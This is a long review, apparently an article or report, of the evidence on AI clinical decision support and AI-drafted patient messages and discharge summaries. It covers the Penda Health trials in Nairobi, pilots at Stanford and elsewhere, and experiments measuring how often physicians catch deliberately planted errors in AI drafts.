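Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but are not physicians. With Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes the history, diagnosis and treatment, and the software gives feedback on each part as soon as she moves to the next. Hospital drafting systems use the reverse order, with the software drafting and a physician reviewing. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

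AI Consult shows a green check mark if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens over the record, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, though she doesn't have to change her decision. She forms her own view before seeing the software's feedback, so she can't simply accept a finished plan, but she can dismiss a good warning.

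*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool's introduction at 15 of the clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. It also ran in the background for the other half, but they never saw its alerts. The researchers then asked 108 physicians to check the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors, without telling them which clinicians had the tool.

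From March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The drop in treatment errors amounted to one fewer for every 14 visits, which implies that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Rates that high are possible because the raters counted many kinds of problem as errors, from the wrong medicine to missing advice about follow-up.

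The main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies, but now wrote down the answer, would appear to make fewer errors without treating anyone differently. When language models rated the notes instead, the fall in treatment errors looked larger, at 19 to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have been learning to write notes that satisfy a language model. Still, the physician raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which longer notes would not easily explain.

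Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They didn't know who had used the tool, so random disagreement would tend to make a real difference harder to detect and would be unlikely to create a false one.

The software's benefit also depended a good deal on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. A hospital that bought similar software without the coaching might see little benefit.

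The study's results for patients were weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physician raters, so an independent trial would be desirable.

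### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that trial in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It began at Penda on April 22, 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. The researchers used a cluster-randomized design, randomizing clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who learned something from the software could also use it when treating patients without the software.

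The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The physicians who judged each case did not know which clinicians had the tool.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
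| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in a sample of notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Failure in 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, no significant difference |
| Typical consultation | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients at the clinics with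 more AI users did worse for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

The results of the stricter trial and the earlier study are compatible. Both found better notes and plans with the tool. In the trial's review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. The earlier study found no clear benefit in how patients felt, and neither study found a measurable change in their recovery.

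Even if the earlier result was entirely real, this trial would probably have missed the tool's effect on patients. Without AI, about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. If treatment errors caused all of those failures and the tool prevented 13% of them, it would prevent fewer than three failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the rate, or ten fewer failures per 1,000.

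In practice the effect would be even smaller, because most of the errors the raters found can't have led to treatment failure within two weeks. They found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet about 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure. Many people with a cough or fever recover whatever the clinician prescribes. Other errors do their harm later or to someone else. Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes a crisis within two weeks, and an unnecessary antibiotic can encourage resistant bacteria.

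The clinicians also took only some of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Antibiotic use for fever and treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure did not clearly improve, and decisions like these would have to change before patients did better.

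Clinicians' experience in the first study may also have narrowed the gap. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, apparently because they had learned to avoid the usual mistakes. If some of them joined the trial's comparison group, they would have brought that knowledge with them.

Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for. A trial that counted only return visits could record an unnecessary antibiotic as a success, which is a good reason to have physicians judge the cases as well.

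### The deaths in the first study

Penda's safety reports from the first study include two deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The software ran in the background and produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen and a fresh assessment of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

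Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen the advice and followed it. That is plausible, since the alerts were specific and concerned the right organs. But the judgment was made in hindsight by an organization assessing its own tool. Among clinicians without access to the advice, 45 to 50% of visits had at least one part rated red on its first check. A warning that common doesn't identify the patient who is about to die, and a clinician who saw it all day might well have clicked past it.

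The hidden alerts also raise an ethical question, because software had flagged a patient who later died and nobody treating that patient could see the warning. Penda can fairly justify the comparison, since it did not yet know whether the alerts did any good and these clinicians were giving the care they would have given anyway. Still, a hospital that runs software silently could ask a clinician to watch for the few alerts that suggest immediate danger. This seems worth doing, even though it would slightly weaken the experiment.

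Penda found no case in which the software's advice caused harm, but in three reports the software failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a pregnant woman received a medicine that is unsafe in the first trimester. In the later trial, six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the software. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

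### Measuring what the physician adds

None of these studies measures what physician sign-off adds to an AI plan. In Boston the physicians never saw the AI plans, at Cedars-Sinai they may not have looked at them, and in Nairobi the clinicians wrote the plans themselves. The Boston ratings are a fair way to compare the plans as written. The Nairobi trial is the best evidence here on whether AI changes patients' health, because only it both used random assignment and took patient outcomes as its main measure.

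Larger studies alone would not fill the gap. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. As the review points out, the clinicians had access to the list, so the figure measures how often they agreed with the software, not how often it was right.

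A better study would randomly assign patients either to a physician working as usual or to one who reviews an AI draft, and follow both groups. A cheaper version would ask physicians to record their own plan before seeing the draft, then compare it with the plan they sign. Blinded raters could identify the cases where the draft improved the physician's plan and those where it made the plan worse.

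Some of the Nairobi results may apply elsewhere, but the size of the effect probably won't. Most of Penda's patients are young, only 1.5% of those in the trial were over 55, and about 60% had a fever or an infection. A typical hospital patient in the United States is older and takes more medicines, so a poor plan could harm them in more ways. Physicians there also train much longer than clinical officers, which may leave fewer errors for the software to correct.

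Penda is unusual even among Kenyan clinics, because earlier automatic reminders and other quality improvement work had already raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Less organized clinics might gain more from AI Consult but might also struggle to provide the coaching that made it work.

The practical lessons seem more likely to apply elsewhere. Clinicians anywhere can ignore alerts, and better notes are weak evidence of better health. The low cost may also carry over. Using the model in the trial cost about four US cents per patient, although that excludes the work of building and running the system.

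Hospitals could also measure the effect on patients' outcomes more easily than Penda could. When only 2% of patients have a bad outcome, researchers need a very large trial to detect a modest improvement. On a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate or return within a month, they could detect the same proportional improvement with roughly a twelfth as many patients.

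## Drafted messages and discharge summaries in daily use

Clinicians in many hospitals handle drafted messages and discharge summaries every day, so these documents are better evidence than treatment plans of what busy people do with a draft. The health record logs whether a clinician used the draft and how long she took, details that are missing for Care Connect and Cedars-Sinai.

### How a reply is drafted

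Suppose the woman with the urinary infection writes through the portal on the second day of her antibiotic that the burning has not gone, and asks whether she needs a different medicine. Software inside the health record sends a language model her message, parts of her record and the hospital's standing instructions on content and tone. The model drafts a reply, perhaps telling her that symptoms often take two or three days to settle and that she should book an appointment if they last longer.

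The clinician sees the draft below the message and chooses between "Start with Draft", which opens the text for editing, and "Start Blank Reply". NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a deployment in which clinicians could also ignore both and use their ordinary reply screen.

The quality of the draft depends heavily on which parts of the record the model receives. At Stanford, one of the first hospital systems to try the feature, the model had only limited information from the record, according to Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. In another 2024 pilot, English and colleagues also gave the model the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit, which made some of the replies useful. Without that plan, the model might not have the name of the woman's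 antibiotic or the date she started it.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, all from the United States. Only seven took place in live health records, all using OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Epic's software. Three of those seven reported how often clinicians started from the draft. The table adds a later pilot, *Artificial intelligence-generated draft replies to patient messages in pediatrics*, which also covered obstetric clinics.

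| Pilot | Who received drafts | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 clinicians and medical assistants | 12% |
| Pediatric and obstetric pilot | Pediatric clinicians | 13.3% |
| Pediatric and obstetric pilot | Obstetric clinicians | 18.3% |
| Afshar and colleagues (2024) | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | The physicians and 17 nurses | 35.8% |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine | 20% |

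*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI drafts and also describes low adoption, with clinicians editing nearly every draft before sending it. It does not independently confirm the earlier finding, because largely the same team wrote both reviews and the two share many studies.

Draft use has been higher in some deployments. In one, clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff used 33%. At a large academic hospital that works in a language other than English, 100 physicians used the draft in 58% of replies, though they kept a large part of its text in fewer than half of those replies.

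These percentages mostly measure how often physicians clicked a button. They include a physician who opens the draft, deletes everything and starts again, but exclude one who reads it and borrows an idea for a reply she types herself. Afshar and colleagues also compared the final replies with the drafts and found that only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

The editing matters for safety. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That figure comes from an older model and a high-risk specialty, so it is a poor guide to current drafts for ordinary questions. It still shows why hospitals did not let the software reply by itself.

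### Time and effort

The drafts have not saved physicians much time. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego, some of whom received drafts while others waited for them or served as a comparison group. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading, probably because they had to read both the message and the draft. They took as long as before to reply, and their replies were significantly longer. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries but rewrite its substance.

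Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time Stanford's clinicians spent reading, writing or replying. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a more favorable result, a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but cautions that reviewing drafts may offset it. Suppose a clinician receives 50 messages, uses 10 of the drafts and saves 20 seconds on each. She gains 200 seconds, but loses all of it if she spends five seconds on each of the 40 drafts she rejects.

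The time saved may also depend on who is replying. In the deployment where clinicians used 43% of drafts, support staff saved 23 seconds per draft they used, while clinicians saved only 3. Support staff presumably answer more routine questions, where a standard reply needs little checking.

Length is part of the problem. Every study in the 2025 review that compared lengths found the AI's text considerably longer than the clinician's. In replies to upset or angry messages, the drafts were about three times as long. Patients may appreciate a fuller answer, but the clinician has to read all of it before signing.

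Clinicians often say that the drafts help. At Stanford, their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly during the pilot, although measured time did not. In a 2024 pilot by Yan and colleagues, 72% of the 40 clinicians who answered a survey thought the tool could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought it could reduce time in the inbox. Garcia and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that editing may be less tiring than writing.

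The surveys may also overstate the benefits, because only 73 of Stanford's 162 clinicians answered them and people who disliked the tool may have been less likely to respond. The pediatric result is particularly hard to interpret because those clinicians left almost seven in eight drafts unused, yet reported a significant fall in task load and were more likely than the obstetric clinicians to recommend the tool. A few drafts could bring relief if they answered the messages that clinicians most dread writing, but their survey answers might also reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

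### Comparing drafts with clinicians' own replies

The live pilots used an older model, so their low use rates might reflect its weaknesses. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 2,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, set aside from 146,000 they collected at Dartmouth Health, a rural hospital system. They asked how much a clinician would have to change a draft to turn it into the reply she would have written herself.

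None of the drafts went to a real patient. Three of the six models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The other three, which the paper calls commercial, were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS. To protect privacy, the researchers limited these three to partly synthetic messages.

To score a draft, another language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. The result is two fractions:

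- Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. She would have to add the rest.
- Precision is the share of the draft that matches her reply. She would have to delete the rest.

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The researchers interpret it as the share of editing the draft would save, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort.

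Gemini did best, with instructions that explained what kinds of content clinicians include in their replies. Its recall was 43% and its precision 20%, so a clinician would delete four-fifths of the draft and still write more than half of the reply. Its average score was 0.26, which implies 26% less editing. One small model came close, at 25%, after the researchers trained it on preferred and less preferred replies.

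The saving of a quarter is close to the 24% achieved when one clinician's reply served as the draft for another. The score therefore depends a good deal on how differently clinicians write, and a good draft can score badly. In practice, a clinician would probably leave in some acceptable sentences that she would not have written. That would make editing quicker than the test implies, but the patient would then receive some advice only because the software proposed it.

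The content of the drafts is more worrying than the score. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts from the small models without special instructions or training. The same models recommended treatment or tests in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. For example, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply said the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

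That draft would be easy to approve because it is polite and plausible and answers the patient's message. The physician would have to notice that the message called for a question instead of an answer. Training the small models on the kinds of content clinicians include raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%, so developers can partly fix this weakness.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the text. If they have to edit 75%, he thinks writing from scratch may be quicker. By the study's measure, the best models still leave physicians with about three-quarters of the editing. That figure is only roughly comparable to Burdick's percentages, since he was not using the study's formula.

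### Why most drafts go unused

A use rate of 15% could mean that clinicians carefully select the good drafts, that most drafts are poor, or that nobody reads them. A hospital should be pleased in the first case, improve the software in the second, and reconsider whether clinicians need it in the third.

There is a little evidence that clinicians select drafts carefully. Hong and colleagues (2025) examined 42 messages and found that clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with computed measures of its quality. Poor drafts are certainly part of the explanation too, since Stanford's clinicians complained about their tone, relevance and accuracy.

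But draft quality can't fully explain the low use rates. After Afshar and colleagues improved the instructions to the model, physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use more of them. Clinicians in Yan and colleagues' study rated 74% of drafts as helpful, far above the use rates in the other pilots. Many replies are also very short, and a physician can type "Yes, that's fine" faster than she can trim a two-paragraph draft.

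Use and approval also vary by role. The use rate in Afshar and colleagues' pilot doubled in the follow-up that included nurses, and nurses in English and colleagues' pilot were the group most likely to recommend the tool. A hospital-wide average could hide the fact that a tool suits nurses who answer routine questions but annoys other staff.

Health record systems could help distinguish these explanations if they logged how long the draft was on the screen, which reply option the clinician chose and how much of the draft was kept in the final message. A physician who looks at a draft for 20 seconds and then starts a blank reply has probably read and rejected it, while one who starts typing at once has probably ignored it. The hospital should also separate messages that needed no written reply, for instance because a nurse phoned the patient, since counting those drafts as rejected makes the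 tool look worse than it is.

The logs would not show whether rejected drafts were good, so independent clinicians could rate a random sample of used and unused drafts without knowing which were which. Clinicians would be selecting well if the unused drafts were clearly worse, but if both groups were equally good, habit or lack of time would more likely explain why some drafts went unused. The ratings would also make a rise in use easier to interpret. If clinicians start accepting 60% of drafts with hardly any editing, the software may have improved or they may have stopped reading carefully.

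### Nightly discharge summaries at Stanford

Physicians have been more willing to use drafts of discharge summaries, which tell the patient's next clinicians what happened in hospital and what remains to be done. April Liang, a hospital physician, estimates in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that each summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write. She and her colleagues tested MedAgentBrief, software that drafts the account of the hospital stay, on a 24-bed unit between August 1 and October 11, 2025.

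The software used Gemini 2.5 Pro and worked in stages, which *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes. It first wrote a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then went through the remaining notes in date order, adding important information from each and tagging every new statement with its source note. Finally, it looked for claims the notes did not support. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email every morning and could ignore them.

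Clinicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. A discharge summary is long and required, so a draft can save more work than it would for a two-line message. The use rates for messages and summaries also count different things. The software wrote a new summary draft for each patient every night, 1,274 in all, and the rate would be only 17% if every draft were counted.

The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and a possibility of mild harm in 11, which they mostly thought unlikely.

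They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly recorded the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A physician reading it could easily have mistaken them for a continuation of the original treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

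The sample probably makes the software look better than it is. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use, and some of the unused drafts may have been worse. The unit's patients were also less severely ill than many hospital patients.

Stanford kept using the tool for another six months, then replaced it in April 2026 with a similar one from the company that supplies its health record system. The hospital can't assume that the pilot's error rates apply to the new product. François Grolleau, who helped lead the study, says the team plans to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

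### Minutes saved and minutes imagined

More than 65% of the physicians thought the software saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The health record's logs showed no significant saving. The largest saving for any one physician was apparently 2.9 minutes, from a median of 10.7 minutes to 7.8. TechTarget gives 2.9 minutes as the average, but Stanford also describes three minutes as the best case. Only seven physicians had earlier records to compare, and two of them became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes.

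A physician who used to spend about 11 minutes in a discharge summary can't save 15 minutes there. But the logs covered only time spent in the summary. The software may have saved physicians some reading of old notes beforehand, which would make their estimates more plausible. The logs may also have missed time spent reading the drafts, which arrived by email, so the true saving could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

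As with messages, the physicians felt better even though they were hardly faster. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers think revising a draft takes less mental effort than writing one, which would explain the result. However, only 10 physicians completed both surveys, two reported more burnout, and the average score for mental effort did not change significantly. The study also had no comparison group, so a quieter season on the ward could have produced some of the improvement.

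### What the summaries left out

MedAgentBrief's source tags make false statements easier to check by pointing to the right note. Omissions have no tags, so physicians have to search the notes to find them, which repeats much of the work the software was supposed to save. The software's own final check looked for unsupported claims in the text, so it didn't catch omissions either. That may be one reason the physicians reported few hallucinations but many omissions.

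Other tests suggest a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination was serious. The software changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could prompt the wrong treatment.

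At Stanford, the omitted content typically fell into three groups, one of which was discharge plans for stable chronic conditions. If a patient is admitted with pneumonia and her diabetes stays under control, both the software and the physician are likely to focus on the pneumonia. The summary can then describe the whole illness accurately but omit whether her primary care physician should continue the diabetes medicine at the same dose.

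Drafts also left out uncertainty about the diagnosis. The notes might record that the team treated pneumonia but could not rule out heart failure, while the draft mentions only pneumonia. Everything in the draft agrees with the notes, so a physician checking it for factual errors would find none. But if the patient is still breathless two weeks later, the next physician may see no reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

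In the remaining group, the draft mentioned the detail but gave it too little emphasis. A recommendation to repeat a scan in three months might sit in the middle of a paragraph about antibiotics. A reviewer using a checklist would mark it as present, but a hurried reader could still miss it.

The researchers argue that physicians could identify these omissions during review and that none changed immediate decisions about care. The first point is partly circular, because the study recorded only omissions that a physician had noticed. The true rate could be higher than 25%. To find out, someone else would have to compare the drafts with the full record, or researchers would have to remove facts deliberately and see who notices. The second point is reassuring about the day of discharge, but a missing plan for diabetes or a forgotten scan would do harm in the following months, and the pilot did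 not follow patients for that long.

Liang found the drafts most helpful for patients with long, complicated stays whom she had met only shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia, which was not the reason for the stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. A draft may well include things that a physician new to such a patient would miss, but that physician is also the least likely to realize that something is missing from the draft.

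## How often reviewing clinicians catch errors

A hospital's logs can show that a physician opened, changed and sent a draft, but not which errors she missed, because nobody has a list of the errors in a live system's drafts. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many remain after review.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

The test closest to daily practice is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

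- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

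Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A high editing rate in a live system is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are catching errors, because they may only be fixing the tone.

The ketoacidosis case is the most worrying because the child had textbook signs, yet only five physicians flagged the problem. Most primary care physicians would probably think of ketoacidosis if they read such a message without a draft. A draft about stomach viruses gives them a plausible answer before they have started thinking. However, the study had no group answering the same messages unaided, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the diagnosis anyway.

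In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Clinicians who miss an error don't know they missed it, so a hospital can't use their satisfaction to judge how well they review.

The true share of errors that physicians catch could be well above or below one-third. The sample was only twenty physicians, and they might have read more carefully if a real child had been ill. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error. Reviewers would have less reason to be suspicious of a better drafting system, and might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

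In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham had cancer physicians answer invented patient messages themselves and also edit replies drafted by GPT-4. About 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm or death if sent unedited. The physicians' edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to the replies they wrote on their own.

That drift may help patients when a draft includes useful advice that a hurried physician would leave out. But it also means that the software influences what patients hear even when a physician rewrites part of the text. The drift probably depends more on how people edit than on the model, so the finding may be less outdated than the 7% figure. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, told TechTarget that human review is an essential safety step but not a complete solution.

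### Wrong advice in randomized trials

A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, could see its unaltered advice, while the others could see advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

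Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the faulty version scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The faulty version contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the gap in those three was presumably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests an even larger effect on those who did.

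The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. This difference may overstate the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison group received correct suggestions in all six cases, which may have raised its scores. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference came from wrong suggestions and how much from the lack of correct ones.

An experiment with radiologists has the same limitation but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For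 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

Physicians do not defer to wrong AI advice in every experiment. Orson Xu of Columbia University led a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if it gave a convincing explanation, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more often. Because physicians evidently resist bad advice in some conditions but not others, a catch rate from one task is a poor guide to another.

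### Treatment decisions

Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, but a physician who signs a treatment plan also has to judge what to do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their patients' results that an AI system was wrong. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

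In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others. That is about 10 fewer treated patients out of 30, and at those recovery rates about five of them would have stayed ill because of a false label.

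The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest, although the correct rating for both was zero.

These experiments were highly artificial. The physicians had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the common hope that reviewers will learn a system's weaknesses by using it. Learning would often be harder in a hospital, because the physician who approves a plan may never hear what happened to the patient.

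Physicians can also wrongly leave out good advice from AI. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for cases in which a generalist had sought a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with a chatbot and two with any tool they liked. The plans were better with AI, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate steps that the chatbot had suggested. Plans that included those steps would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's.

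In that study, the physician wrote the plan and had to add each good suggestion herself. With a drafting system, every suggestion, good or bad, stays in the plan unless the physician deletes it. Hospitals might therefore gain more from drafts than from chatbots if the drafts are good enough.

### How good review has to be

The share of errors that reviewers need to catch depends on how often AI drafts and unaided clinicians make harmful errors. Let e be the share of drafts with a harmful error, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and h the share of cases in which a clinician working without AI makes a harmful error. The share of drafts that reach patients with a harmful error is then e × (1 − d). Drafting with review is at least as safe as unaided care if this share is no larger than h, so the break-even catch rate is d = 1 − h/e.

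Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and that an unaided clinician makes such an error in 1.5% of cases. Reviewers then have to catch 1 − 1.5/5, or 70%, of the errors just to match unaided care. The table shows the result for other values.

| Harmful errors per 1,000 drafts | Share caught | Errors that reach patients | Errors in unaided care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 15 | 15 |
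| 50 | 60% | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 33% | 33 | 15 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 15 |

At roughly the catch rate from Biro and colleagues' simulation (third row), more than twice as many errors reach patients as in unaided care. In the last row, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, but patients are much safer because the drafts contain so few. If drafts have a lower error rate than clinicians, the formula gives a negative number, which means the drafts would be safer than unaided care even without review.

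The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of the real values. The best stand-in for e may come from Wu and colleagues, who tested AI systems on 100 consultation cases and 1,000 variants. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. But physicians had sought a specialist's opinion on these cases, so the rate for a simple urinary infection should be lower.

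The estimates of d come from small simulations with errors that researchers chose, and h depends heavily on what counts as harmful. In Nairobi, raters found a treatment error in more than half of visits without AI, but very few patients suffered measurable harm within two weeks. A hospital using the formula has to judge the drafts and its clinicians' unaided work by the same standard.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, and Wu and colleagues found that they accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. If reviewers caught 80% of false statements but only 30% of omissions, and four-fifths of the errors were omissions, they would catch 40% of errors overall. The same reviewers would score 80% on a test that planted only false statements.

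The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of review, because it counts only errors that were in the draft. A reviewer can make a good plan worse, as some did in the g-AMIE trial, or reject it and make a mistake in her own. Figures for one model in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) indicate that 27.4% of the outputs physicians trusted were wrong and 52.9% of those they distrusted were correct. If reviewers rejected a fifth of all sound drafts and wrote their own plans with an error rate of 1.5%, they would add about three harmful errors per 1,000 cases.

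### Whether vigilance can be the main safeguard

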